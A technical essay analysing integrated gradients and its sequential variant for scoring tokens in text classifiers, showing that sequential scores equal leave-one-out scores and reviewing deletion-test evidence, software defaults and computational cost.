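Here g gives the position on the path at time t, and c_k is a time between t_k and t_(k+1). The times must increase, but the position may go back and forth. For example, if the output equals the input, and the input goes from 0 to 1.2 and then back to 1, the steps contribute +1.2 and −0.2, which add up to the correct change in output, 1.

Enguehard is right about the calculus, but there is another reason to want monotonic paths. Counterexamples from Lundstrom and colleagues show that a path that reverses direction can satisfy completeness and still produce absurd scores.

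Even without the requirement, the path would have to cross the space between real words, because completeness depends on a continuous path. If we evaluate the gradient only at the words, the steps may be too coarse. For example, suppose the only real words for the saturated function from earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), are at 0 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first word and 0 at the second, so a single step of length 2 gives a score of 2 or 0, depending on which end we use. Getting the correct score, 1, requires points between the words. A word-approximation error of zero therefore describes only the points where the software evaluated the gradient.

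### Near the zero baseline in large models

The experiments so far used small classifiers with a padding or mask baseline. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examines the straight line from an all-zero baseline in Llama 3.2, a decoder-only model. The paper proposes scoring tokens by the size of the gradient at the real input. An appendix compares this method with integrated gradients on one sentence. The plain gradient linked the prediction "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia". Integrated gradients gave much higher scores to the first few tokens, which had no obvious connection with the prediction.

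To find out why, Liu and colleagues plotted the size of each token's gradient at different points on the line. At α ≈ 0.01, where the input is close to all zeros, the gradients were very large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, falling roughly exponentially with position. They attribute this to attention sinks, early tokens that draw a lot of attention regardless of their content. At intermediate values of α, the largest gradients often belonged to function words such as "and". The pattern resembled that of the plain gradient only near α = 1. Liu and colleagues conclude that the stretch near zero dominates the integral and distorts the scores.

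Such large gradients are unsurprising because Llama rescales token vectors. Adding 0.01 at right angles to a vector of length 0.01 turns it by 45 degrees, which is a big change after rescaling, while the same addition barely turns a vector of length 1.

However, a large gradient does not always produce a large token score. Consider a token with two coordinates and the function

F = (x1 − x2)/(x1 + x2)

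which, like a rescaled vector, depends on the direction of (x1, x2) but not on its length. A tiny constant in the denominator, as in real rescaling steps, makes the output 0 at the baseline. At the input (1, 1) the output is also 0. At the point (α, α), the slopes are 1/(2α) and −1/(2α), so they grow from ±0.5 at the input to ±50 at α = 0.01. With 20 evenly spaced steps, the coordinate scores are about +1.80 and −1.80. Their signed sum is 0, which is correct because the output did not change. The square root of the sum of their squares, though, is about 2.54.

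Liu and colleagues score tokens in the second way, so their result may partly reflect how they combine the coordinates. Repeating the analysis with signed sums would show how much of the early tokens' dominance remains. Their standard 20-point grid also starts at α = 0.05, so it misses α ≈ 0.01, where they found the most extreme gradients. The distortion may well extend to 0.05, but their one example does not show how much it contributes to the scores in their benchmark. Integrated gradients usually did worse than their methods in that benchmark (covered in a later section), but did better on one combination of model and task.

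Even so, this is more direct evidence about the path than a comparison of final scores, because it shows which stretch of the line the gradients come from. It applies most clearly to the all-zero baseline, because a line from a padding or mask token does not shrink every embedding towards zero, although it may have other problematic stretches.

### When nothing happens along the path

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, raise a different objection to the straight line: it may run entirely through a region where the function is flat. Their example is

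f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2)

with a baseline of (−1, −1) and an input of (0, 0). Along the line, the quantity inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2. It stays negative, so the output and both slopes are 0 throughout, and integrated gradients gives (0, 0). Pramanik and colleagues regard this as a failure because the inputs do influence the function elsewhere. At (2.1, 0), for instance, the output is 0.1.

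But the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 0, and (0, 0) is a sensible answer. The output rises to 0.1 at a different input. If we explain that input with the same baseline, the ReLU is active for the last 0.1/4.1 of the line, and the scores are about 0.076 for x1 and 0.024 for x2, which add up to 0.1.

The example doesn't favour HETA, the paper's own method, either. HETA combines the function's curvature at the input with the change in the prediction when a token is masked, and weights the result by how attention carries information to the output. At (0, 0) the function is flat, so its curvature is zero, and setting either input back to −1 leaves the output unchanged at 0.

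A small change to the example makes the objection much stronger. Scores that add up to 0 need not all be 0, since two words can have opposite effects. Let x1 stand for "good" and x2 for "not", with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let the output be

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5)

The output is 0.5 if "good" appears without "not", and 0 otherwise. With both words present and a baseline of (0, 0), the line passes through the points (α, α), where the quantity inside the ReLU is always −0.5, so integrated gradients gives both words 0. Yet removing "not" raises the output from 0 to 0.5, so the leave-one-out score for "not" is −0.5. Shapley values, which add one word at a time, give 0.25 to "good" and −0.25 to "not".

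Here integrated gradients misses something that a user would want to know, because every point where the output changes is off its path. Both words fade in together, so the path never comes close to a text that contains "good" without "not". The gaps between word embeddings are not the cause, so keeping every point close to a real word would not help as long as the words still moved in step.

### What would show that the path harms the scores?

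An experiment to test whether points between word embeddings make attributions less faithful would have to vary only the path's distance from those embeddings. Every path would need the same baseline, the same replacement token in the deletion test, and enough points to bring its completeness error below the same limit. Each text would need many paths at different distances from the word embeddings, including random detours that do not approach them. If the points between embeddings are harmful, faithfulness should improve steadily as the paths get closer to word embeddings, and the random detours should not improve it.

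Another test is to train several copies of a classifier from different random starting values. The copies may give nearly the same outputs on real texts but different outputs at points between those texts, like x1 · x2 and x1 · x2². Researchers could divide each token's integrated gradients score into the parts that come from different stretches of the line. If the copies agreed on leave-one-out scores but disagreed on integrated gradients, mainly in the stretches furthest from words, the off-word points would be the likely cause. If the scores agreed throughout, the gaps between words would be a minor concern for that classifier.

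Either test would reveal little about the effect of garbled sentences. To isolate that effect, a comparison has to keep the interpolated points between word embeddings and vary only whether the other tokens stay fixed while one token changes.

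## How does sequential integrated gradients work, and what does it measure?

Sequential integrated gradients gives each token its own baseline, which is the real text with only that token replaced. For "junk" in the junk-food review, the path runs from the review with a mask token in place of "junk" to the real review. The other tokens keep their real embeddings throughout. Enguehard wants the intermediate sentences to stay as close in meaning to the original as possible. He adds that the procedure resembles how BERT and similar models were trained, which also involved hiding only some of the words.

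### One token at a time

Let x̄^i be the table of embeddings for the text with token i masked. The score of the j-th coordinate of token i is

SIG_ij = (x_ij − x̄_ij) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄^i + α(x − x̄^i))/∂x_ij dα

Here x̄_ij is the j-th number in the mask token's embedding. The formula looks like that of integrated gradients, but the tables x̄^i and x differ in only one row. In every other row x − x̄^i is zero, so changing α moves only token i. The whole procedure has six steps:

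1. Choose the target output and the replacement token.
2. Mask token i and leave the rest of the text as it is.
3. For each of m values of α, move the embedding of token i that fraction of the way back to its real value, run the model, and compute the gradient of the target.
4. Average the m gradients, multiply the average for each coordinate of token i by x_ij − x̄_ij, and add up the results to get the token's score.
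5. Restore the token and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next one.
6. Divide every token's score by ‖SIG‖, a measure of the overall size of the scores.

Enguehard doesn't specify the measure of size in step 6. The examples below use the Euclidean norm of the token scores, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For scores of 0.3 and 0.4, the norm is 0.5, so the normalised scores are 0.6 and 0.8.

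The name "sequential" is slightly misleading, because the order of the tokens makes no difference. Step 5 restores the full text before the method moves to the next token. *Noiser* (2025), which proposes a competing method, describes the technique as breaking the change to the input into sequential steps. That could suggest that the words enter one after another and stay in place. If they did, the result would be one of the staircase paths from the section on axioms, which give all the credit in each toy model to a single word.

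### The token score is a leave-one-out score

The proof of completeness for integrated gradients also works here, one token at a time. Because only token i moves, its coordinates account for the whole change in output along the path:

Σ_j SIG_ij = F(x) − F(x̄^i)

Enguehard states this equation as the form of completeness that his method satisfies. The right-hand side is the output on the real text minus the output with token i masked, which is the token's leave-one-out score. So before normalisation, and with exact integration, sequential integrated gradients gives every token its leave-one-out score. If the classifier gives the review a 0.95 probability of being negative, and 0.80 with "junk" masked, both methods give "junk" a score of 0.15.

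This is a deduction from Enguehard's equation. His paper does not state it or mention leave-one-out. Sundararajan and colleagues came close to it in 2017 when they discussed inputs that differ from the baseline in one variable.

Other researchers seem to treat sequential integrated gradients and leave-one-out as distinct methods. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) scores each of BERT's input tokens by how much the correct class's logit drops when the token is replaced with the mask token. The paper calls this occlusion, a common name for leave-one-out. *Noiser* lists occlusion and sequential integrated gradients as separate methods to compare with its own. In *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2024) classify the sequential method as gradient-based and occlusion as perturbation-based.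 That is a fair description of how software computes them, but it obscures the fact that both give the same score when computed exactly.

*Binding Mode Matters* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, proves the same identity. It scores a fragment of a molecule by setting the fragment's features to zero and measuring the change in a predicted energy, and it shows that this change equals the integrated gradients along the straight line from the intact molecule to the altered one. The paper presents the identity as a point in favour of removing fragments, because it means that the score accounts for saturation. This holds when a fragment saturates the output alone, like the single variable in f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), but not when two fragments are each enough to saturate the output, as in the capped-sum model, because removing one of them then changes nothing.

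### What the integral still adds

An exact token score depends only on the model's output on the real text and its output with the token masked, so the model's behaviour between those two points cannot affect the score. In the previous section, integrated gradients gave different scores for x1 · x2 and x1 · x2², even though the two functions agree on every text. Sequential integrated gradients gives (1, 1) for both.

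Using a path that isn't straight doesn't change the exact scores either. Enguehard's code repository includes a version of his method, left out of the paper, that combines it with discretized integrated gradients. If this version and the original start from the same masked text, they must give each token the same exact score, because their paths have the same endpoints. Any difference in practice is numerical error. The sequential method therefore avoids both objections to the straight line, that it passes through garbled sentences and through points between words, although the mask token may still represent a missing word poorly.

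The integral divides the token's score among the coordinates of its embedding. Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, a and b, and the output is a · b² when the rest of the text is fixed. If the mask's embedding is (0, 0) and the real token's is (1, 1), then a scores 1/3 and b scores 2/3. Leave-one-out gives only their sum, 1.

Few users need these separate scores, since a single embedding coordinate rarely has a known meaning. Software sometimes combines them by taking their Euclidean norm instead of their sum, but the resulting token score is no longer the leave-one-out score, and it depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a token moves by (1, 1) and the average gradient is (1, −1). The coordinate scores are 1 and −1, with a sum of 0 and a norm of about 1.41. If we rotate all the embeddings by 45 degrees and have the network first undo the rotation, its output for each text stays the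 same. But the movement becomes (1.41, 0) and the average gradient becomes (0, −1.41), so both coordinate scores are 0. The sum is still 0, but the norm has dropped from 1.41 to 0.

With a finite number of steps, the method only approximates leave-one-out. For example, when a single token moves from 0 to 2 in the saturated function f, sampling the gradient at the right-hand ends of 10 intervals gives the token a score of 0.80 instead of 1. With one step, the method uses only the gradient at the real text, so it reduces to gradient times input with the mask as its baseline. Adding steps moves the scores towards leave-one-out. In Enguehard's deletion tests on BERT, 50 steps did slightly better than 10, which is consistent with this but only weak evidence for it.

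The exact score for a token is F(x) − F(x̄^i), so it is easy to check the numerical error of an approximate score by comparing the two. But computing the exact score makes the approximation unnecessary.

### The toy models again

In the product model, x1 · x2, the path for word 1 runs from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The slope with respect to x1 is x2, which is 1 throughout, so word 1 scores 1. In the capped-sum model, min(1, x1 + x2), the same path starts with the sum already at 1, so the output stays at its cap and word 1 scores 0. Word 2 gets the same score as word 1 in both models.

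The table adds the model of "good" and "not" from the previous section, in which "good" counts only when "not" is absent.

| Model | Change in output from both absent to both present | Integrated gradients | Sequential, before normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, x1 · x2 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Capped sum, min(1, x1 + x2) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| "good" and "not", ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, −0.5) |

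The sequential scores distinguish the product model from the capped sum, which integrated gradients cannot do. They also show that "not" lowers the output, because the path for "not" starts from the text that contains only "good". However, the scores for the two words in the product model add up to twice the actual change in output, and both words in the capped sum score zero. A user who sees two zeros may conclude that neither "hideous" nor "confusing" mattered to the classifier, even though either word alone was enough to produce the same output.

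The sum of the scores minus the total change can indicate how the words interact. It is 2 − 1 = 1 for the product model, where the words depend on each other, 0 − 1 = −1 for the capped sum, where they duplicate each other, and 0 for a purely additive model. It is also 0 for a text that contains one pair of each kind, because the two differences cancel, so a small difference does not prove that the words act independently.

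Redundancy is probably common in real text. Reviewers tend to state their verdict more than once in a long review, and a model trained with masks can also predict a hidden word from its neighbours. Words that consist of several tokens are an extreme case. Enguehard refers to words throughout, but his examples score the pieces of "greasiest" separately, and the pieces that remain visible may be enough to identify the word. Each piece could then score close to zero even if masking the whole word would change the prediction. To score the word as a whole, we have to move all its pieces together rather than add up their separate scores.

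Normalisation can also make the scores undefined or misleading. In the capped-sum model their norm is 0, so step 6 divides zero by zero. A trained classifier will seldom give exact zeros, but a small norm can still mislead. If masking either of two adjectives lowers a probability from 0.99 to 0.98, both adjectives score 0.01 before normalisation and 0.71 after it. The two words of the product model also score 0.71 after normalisation, although masking either one lowers that model's output from 1 to 0. Normalisation has removed the difference that made the sequential scores more informative. It doesn't change the ranking within a text, so it doesn't affect deletion tests, but the scores can be read as amounts only before step 6.

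### Which axioms survive

Enguehard claims implementation invariance, completeness for each word, and a form of sensitivity, under which a word scores 0 if masking it leaves the output unchanged. The other entries in this table concern token scores and follow from the leave-one-out formula, assuming that the norm isn't zero.

| Property | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
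| Implementation invariance | yes | yes |
| Sensitivity (a) and (b) | yes | yes |
| Linearity | yes | no |
| Symmetry between whole tokens | yes | yes |
| Completeness for each token | yes | no |
| Completeness for the whole text | no | no |

Normalised scores violate linearity because they stay the same when the model's output doubles, and linearity requires them to double. Both words in the capped sum get 0, but sensitivity (a) still holds because it only applies when a text differs from its baseline in one feature.

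Sequential integrated gradients lacks completeness for the whole text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists this loss and the method's added complexity as drawbacks. Enguehard measured the loss for BERT on SST2 by comparing the sum of all the scores with the change in output when every word goes from masked to real.

| Method | Steps | Gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output |
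|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 50 | 0.304 |
| Integrated gradients | 250 | 0.055 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 10 | 4.93 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 50 | 4.82 |

The gap for integrated gradients is numerical error, so it shrinks as the number of steps grows. Adding steps barely changes the gap for the sequential method, because nearly all of it comes from words that depend on or duplicate each other. Enguehard doesn't say whether he averaged the gaps with or without their signs, so we can't tell from the average whether the scores usually added up to too much or too little.

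### Does the method violate symmetry?

In an appendix, Enguehard argues that sequential integrated gradients does not preserve symmetry between words. He considers a two-word model that ignores word order, so that F(x1, x2) = F(x2, x1). Integrated gradients gives equal scores to two equal words because both start from the same fully masked text. In the sequential method, word 1 starts from (mask, x2) and word 2 from (x1, mask). Enguehard concludes that the scores are equal only if both words are the mask token.

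The conclusion doesn't follow. If both words are w, their scores are

score of word 1 = F(w, w) − F(mask, w)

score of word 2 = F(w, w) − F(w, mask)

The two baselines are different sentences, but the model ignores word order, so F(mask, w) = F(w, mask) and the two words get equal scores. Their coordinate scores match too, because swapping the two positions turns one word's path into the other's.

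Symmetry can still fail between single coordinates of different words, for another reason. Say word 1 has coordinates a1 and b1, word 2 has a2 and b2, and the output is a1 · a2 · b1. Swapping a1 and a2 doesn't change this function. Every coordinate goes from 0 to 1. While word 1 moves, a2 stays at 1 and a1 and b1 both equal α, so the slope with respect to a1 is α, which averages 1/2. While word 2 moves, a1 and b1 stay at 1, so the slope with respect to a2 is 1 throughout. The scores are 1/2 for a1 and 1 for a2, although symmetry requires them to be equal. Ordinary integrated gradients gives each of them 1/3. Enguehard is right that symmetry doesn't hold in general, but his example doesn't show it, and the failure disappears once we add up each word's coordinates. Since word order matters to real language models, neither result makes much practical difference.

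### Models that read from left to right

Most left-to-right models have no mask token, so padding is the usual substitute. Madsen and colleagues object that these models never learn to treat padding as missing information. The sequential method puts the unfamiliar vector at only one position, but the score still measures the effect of putting it there. Leave-one-out can also delete the token, which the sequential method cannot do because a straight path needs two texts of the same length.

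Enguehard suggests applying the method to left-to-right models by scoring one token at a time, keeping the previous tokens fixed, and masking any future tokens the model has already produced. He did not test this suggestion, and it can be read in two ways.

If "future tokens" are the answer tokens after the output token we want to explain, masking them changes nothing, because they cannot affect that token. The procedure is then ordinary sequential integrated gradients, applied to the prompt and the earlier part of the answer.

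If "future tokens" means everything after the token that we are scoring, including the rest of the prompt, the procedure becomes a different method. The score of token i is then

F(x_1, …, x_i, masks) − F(x_1, …, x_(i−1), masks)

When we add up these scores, each intermediate output is added once and subtracted once, leaving only F(x) minus the output on a fully masked text, so completeness holds again. But this is the staircase path that adds the words from left to right, so in the toy models word order again determines which word gets all the credit.

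### What the released software computes

Enguehard's Python library, tint (also called time_interpret), follows the formula. It loops over the positions of the text, interpolates the embedding at one position, keeps the real embeddings everywhere else, and stores only that position's scores. Some of its default settings differ from the paper's:

- If the user supplies no baseline, the code uses zeros instead of the mask token.
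- It places and weights the sample points by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, an integration rule with unevenly spaced points, where the paper describes a Riemann sum.
- It returns one score per coordinate and does not normalise, so the user has to add up the coordinates.

As in ordinary integrated gradients, the library's accuracy check compares the sum of all the scores with the change in output from a fully replaced text. The documentation describes the result as an approximation error, but for the toy models it would be 1 and −1 even if the integration were perfect. Adding integration steps will not bring it to zero, so users should run a separate check for each token.

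Inseq, a toolkit for explaining generative models, also offers the method, and its *gradient attribution* module cites Enguehard's code as the original implementation. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, a copy of the project's release notes, Inseq's default used to match Enguehard's procedure of adding up the coordinate scores and dividing by a norm. It now takes the Euclidean norm of each token's coordinate scores and rescales the results to add up to 1. This removes the signs of the scores, and a token can rank first even if masking it leaves the output unchanged.

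Inseq's *Attribution Methods* page lists occlusion as a separate, perturbation-based method. By default, it replaces one token's embedding at a time with that of the "unknown word" token and records the change in output. Its scores should match those of the sequential method, up to numerical error, given the same replacement token, the same target and a plain sum over coordinates. Comparing the scores would be an easy way to test both implementations.

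### Cost

For a text of N tokens, sequential integrated gradients with m steps needs N × m forward passes and as many backward passes. Leave-one-out needs N + 1 forward passes. Sentences in SST2 average about 25 words. In the table, each word counts as one token and, as before, each backward pass counts very roughly as two forward passes.

| Method, 25 tokens | Forward passes | Backward passes | Approximate total, in forward passes |
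|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Sequential, 10 steps | 250 | 250 | 750 |
| Sequential, 50 steps | 1,250 | 1,250 | 3,750 |

Part of the extra work is wasted, because each backward pass in tint computes gradients for every position in the text and the code keeps only those for one position.

Enguehard calls the running time an important drawback. On one Nvidia T4 GPU, SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes took about an hour per model. For 2,000 of the longer IMDB reviews, DistilBERT took about two days, and BERT and RoBERTa took about five days each, or more than three minutes per review. At 50 steps, sequential integrated gradients needs about 150 times as much computation as leave-one-out. Leave-one-out could therefore probably have scored the same reviews with BERT in roughly an hour.

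Enguehard recommends using fewer steps to save time on long texts. Leave-one-out, which he did not include in his comparison, saves far more time, and its token scores contain no integration error. There is little reason to compute the gradients unless someone needs scores for individual embedding coordinates.

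## Does the sequential variant explain classifiers better?

Sequential integrated gradients did better than ordinary integrated gradients on most of the deletion tests that Enguehard ran in 2023. The lead is small when both methods use the mask token as their baseline, and two comparisons that other researchers published in 2025 mostly failed to reproduce it. Deletion tests also suit the sequential method, because it scores each token by the effect of masking it.

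### The 2023 experiment

Enguehard followed Sanyal and Ren's set-up, with the same three models and three collections of film reviews. He compared six methods: gradient times input, DeepLIFT, GradientShap, and the ordinary, discretized and sequential versions of integrated gradients. All three measures used the top 20 per cent of tokens, which is five tokens in a sentence of 25.

Each cell of the table gives the result for ordinary integrated gradients, then the result for the sequential version, both with the mask baseline. Bold marks the cells where the ordinary version did better.

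| Dataset and model | Log-odds (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | −1.96, −2.02 | 0.445, 0.473 | 0.151, 0.099 |
| SST2, RoBERTa | −1.44, −1.62 | 0.405, 0.440 | 0.226, 0.216 |
| SST2, BERT | −0.981, −1.19 | 0.345, 0.392 | 0.352, 0.312 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | −1.50, −1.95 | 0.534, 0.564 | 0.043, 0.004 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | −1.35, −1.37 | **0.441, 0.404** | 0.033, 0.000 |
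| IMDB, BERT | −1.58, −2.12 | 0.302, 0.364 | 0.224, 0.124 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | **−0.540, −0.533** | **0.341, 0.331** | 0.163, 0.134 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | −0.787, −0.869 | 0.354, 0.361 | **0.242, 0.251** |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | −1.19, −1.52 | 0.307, 0.390 | 0.410, 0.349 |

The sequential version scored best in 23 of the 27 comparisons, and none of the other four methods beat it in the rest. Its lead in comprehensiveness was largest for BERT, where it ranged from 0.047 to 0.083, and averaged 0.027 over all nine combinations.

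Enguehard describes the improvement as significant, but his tables give no margins of error, and some differences are tiny. The 27 comparisons are also strongly related, because all three measures use the same ranking of the same tokens and DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT. He acknowledges that the models have similar architectures and that every dataset consists of English text labelled for sentiment.

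### How much of the gain comes from the baseline?

With the padding token as the baseline, the sequential version won all 27 comparisons, usually by a wide margin. This table shows comprehensiveness averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and model.

| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.194 | 0.386 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.393 | 0.413 |

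Someone who uses ordinary integrated gradients with padding can therefore get most of the improvement by switching to the mask token, which adds no computation. Switching to the sequential method as well adds only another 0.027.

Enguehard concludes that his method is robust to the choice between the two tokens, and it is more robust than ordinary integrated gradients. Switching tokens produced an average absolute change in comprehensiveness of 0.035 for his method and 0.192 for the ordinary version. For DistilBERT on SST2, the two tokens gave scores of 0.466 and 0.473.

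But in some cases padding and masks gave very different scores, which the average doesn't show. RoBERTa had a comprehensiveness of 0.291 with padding and 0.404 with masks on IMDB, and also did better with masks on the other two datasets. DistilBERT did worse with masks on Rotten Tomatoes, scoring 0.331 compared with 0.378 with padding. The sequential method replaces only one token at a time, so an unsuitable replacement does less damage, but the score still depends on how the model handles that replacement.

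### The comparison at equal computing cost

At 50 steps each, the sequential method takes about 25 times as long as the ordinary one on an average SST2 sentence. Enguehard therefore also compared them with roughly equal computation, using BERT on SST2, by giving the sequential method 10 steps per word and the ordinary one 250 steps in total.

| Method | Steps | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
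|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 50 | −0.981 | 0.345 | 0.352 |
| Integrated gradients | 250 | −0.999 | 0.352 | 0.355 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 × number of words | −0.998 | 0.351 | 0.352 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 10 | −1.14 | 0.373 | 0.322 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 50 | −1.19 | 0.392 | 0.312 |

The sequential method still did better. Using five times as many steps barely changed the results for ordinary integrated gradients, so numerical error cannot explain why it did worse, and the two methods must measure different things.

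This comparison covers one dataset and one model, BERT, on which the sequential version had its largest lead on SST2. It also omits leave-one-out, which produces the same token scores with much less compute.

### The test and the method share an assumption

Enguehard takes his results as a sign that garbled intermediate sentences, which his method avoids, harm integrated gradients. The choice of test could also explain his results, since a method that scores words by masking them should do well on a test that removes them, even if garbled sentences do no harm.

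*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) proves that leave-one-out is the best possible method on two deletion tests. The first test removes the top-ranked word and checks whether the predicted class changes. With two classes, the prediction changes if the probability of the predicted class falls far enough. Leave-one-out ranks first the word whose removal lowers that probability most, so if removing any single word changes the class, removing that one does. The second test removes each word separately and correlates the changes in output with the method's scores. Leave-one-out scores are those changes, so the correlation is always 1.

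The proof doesn't extend to tests that remove several words together, as Enguehard's do. Suppose a model's output is the sum of the product model applied to words 1 and 2 and the capped-sum model applied to words 3 and 4. With all four words present, the output is 2. Leave-one-out gives the words scores of (1, 1, 0, 0). Integrated gradients gives each word 0.5, so we break its ties at random. The table shows how far the output falls as we remove more words in the order of each ranking.

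| Ranking | 1 word removed | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Integrated gradients, on average | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Best possible order | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Leave-one-out does better when the test removes one word but worse when it removes three, because the second word it removes no longer matters and it has not removed both words of the redundant pair by the third removal. The best order removes word 1 and then both words of the redundant pair.

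Results on a trained model were similar. Zhou and Shah tested a RoBERTa classifier on film-review sentences that averaged 19 words. They deleted words outright and averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over every possible cut-off. They also searched directly for the ranking that scores best on the two measures, using beam search, which builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the most promising partial rankings.

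| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Class changes when the top word goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.525 | 0.044 | 16.9% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5% |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.0% |

Leave-one-out did far better than integrated gradients when only the top word was removed, but about the same over all the cut-offs. The shared assumption therefore doesn't guarantee a better score at 20 per cent, and it probably isn't the whole reason for Enguehard's results on IMDB, where 20 per cent of a review can be dozens of words. He used only one cut-off, so this is hard to judge. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages sufficiency over cut-offs of 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. Scores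 at several cut-offs like these would have shown whether the lead shrinks as more words are removed.

LIME and beam search both did much better than leave-one-out here. Both run the model on texts with several words missing, so they can find words that matter only in combination. Direct search therefore suits a user who wants to know which words to delete to change a prediction. The simplest version of beam search took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME.

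### Masked sentences are unlike training text

In any deletion test, the probability may fall because the missing words were important or because the model is reacting to a strange input. BERT's original training masked only a small share of each text, and ordinary fine-tuning masks nothing, but a sufficiency test at 20 per cent hides four fifths of the text.

The sequential method can make the same error as a deletion test that uses the same mask. Suppose masking word A lowers a logit by 1 because the model used the word. Masking word B lowers it by 1.5, but only 0.5 comes from losing the word, and the other 1 is an artifact of putting a mask in that position. The sequential method ranks B first, and the deletion test gives the same ranking, although A mattered more.

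Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, show that the problem is real. They fine-tuned RoBERTa in the ordinary way and then gave it texts containing only masks. It was less accurate than a model that always guesses the most common class. So the masks were misleading the model, not just removing information as they should.

An older remedy is to remove the top-ranked words from the training data and train a new model. This takes a lot of computation, and the test then measures a different model from the one that needs explaining. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar instead fine-tune the original model to handle masked text. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and mask that share of the tokens at random. Across 16 datasets, this did not lower performance on normal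 text. They also ran a statistical test that compares the network's internal values on masked texts with those on its validation data. Masked texts consistently passed only after this fine-tuning.

They then masked each text in stages, recalculating the scores at every stage so that a redundant word could gain credit once the word that duplicated its information was masked. They measured the area between the model's performance curve when masking follows the scores and its curve when masking is random. On SST2, leave-one-out reached 51.6 and integrated gradients 31.8. On bAbI-2, an artificial question-answering dataset, the two were nearly equal, at 40.2 and 40.3.

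Leave-one-out with masks gives the exact sequential score, so the SST2 result is good evidence that the sequential method's lead does not come only from unfamiliar inputs. The shared assumption remains, because both the scores and the test rely on masking words.

Madsen and colleagues, the builders of Steerling-8B, define faithfulness as requiring such training and also requiring that scores predict the effects of interventions to within a tolerance. Enguehard used publicly available fine-tuned classifiers, which probably had no such training.

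### In defence of deletion tests

Deletion tests measure the behaviour of the actual model, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation looks right. Comparing a method with a random ranking also gives some protection against the problem of strange inputs, because removing random words makes a text strange too. A method that does much better than random has probably found something about the particular words. Enguehard's tables contain no random ranking. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, random deletion gave a comprehensiveness of 0.218, well over a third of what integrated gradients achieved.

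A method that targets a test may also exploit the test's quirks. Zhou and Shah looked for this in their beam search, which explicitly targets comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It also needed the fewest deletions to change the predicted class (25 per cent of the words, against 40 for integrated gradients), and it stayed ahead when they added random noise to its rankings. Some tests are bad, however. The random ranking scored best on one of the six they examined, which checks whether the prediction rises steadily as words are restored in order of importance.

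They also used a test that does not depend on deleting words. They assigned new labels to reviews at random, so the original text no longer predicted them, and then planted clues that matched the new labels. A model trained on this data can succeed only by using the clues. The table shows each method's precision, which is the share of planted clues that it ranked at the top. The first figure in each cell is for clues in both classes, and the second is for clues in only one class.

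| Planted clue | Integrated gradients | Leave-one-out | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, such as "terrible" | 0.82, 0.60 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| A short sentence | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.72, 0.79 | 0.67, 0.92 |
| Many small changes, such as "a" for "the" | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.54 |

Leave-one-out found the single-word clues every time, but it did worse than integrated gradients when the clues were spread over about 27 per cent of the words. Spread-out clues probably resemble the capped-sum model, in which removing any one word has little effect because the others remain. The sequential method would probably show the same pattern, although Zhou and Shah deleted words rather than masking them. Their experiment is better evidence than another deletion test because the right answer doesn't depend on how missing words affect the model's output.

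### Independent comparisons since 2023

Few researchers have tested the sequential method independently. Sinha Roy and Kundu used the same three datasets a year later but compared only the ordinary and discretized versions. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), presents the method as a way of explaining text generated by GPT-2, a use Enguehard suggested but did not try. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), "SIG" stands for an unrelated method for images. Only two independent comparisons seem to exist, both from 2025.

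*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* compares the two methods on a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. The comparison used about 4,700 tweets and sentences, with a zero baseline for both methods. The sequential method was no better than the ordinary one, except in comprehensiveness on texts of up to 10 tokens. This exception would be expected under the shared assumption, since removing 20 per cent of 10 tokens removes only two. The sequential method also took ten times as long on short tweets, at 4.66 seconds each against 0.45.

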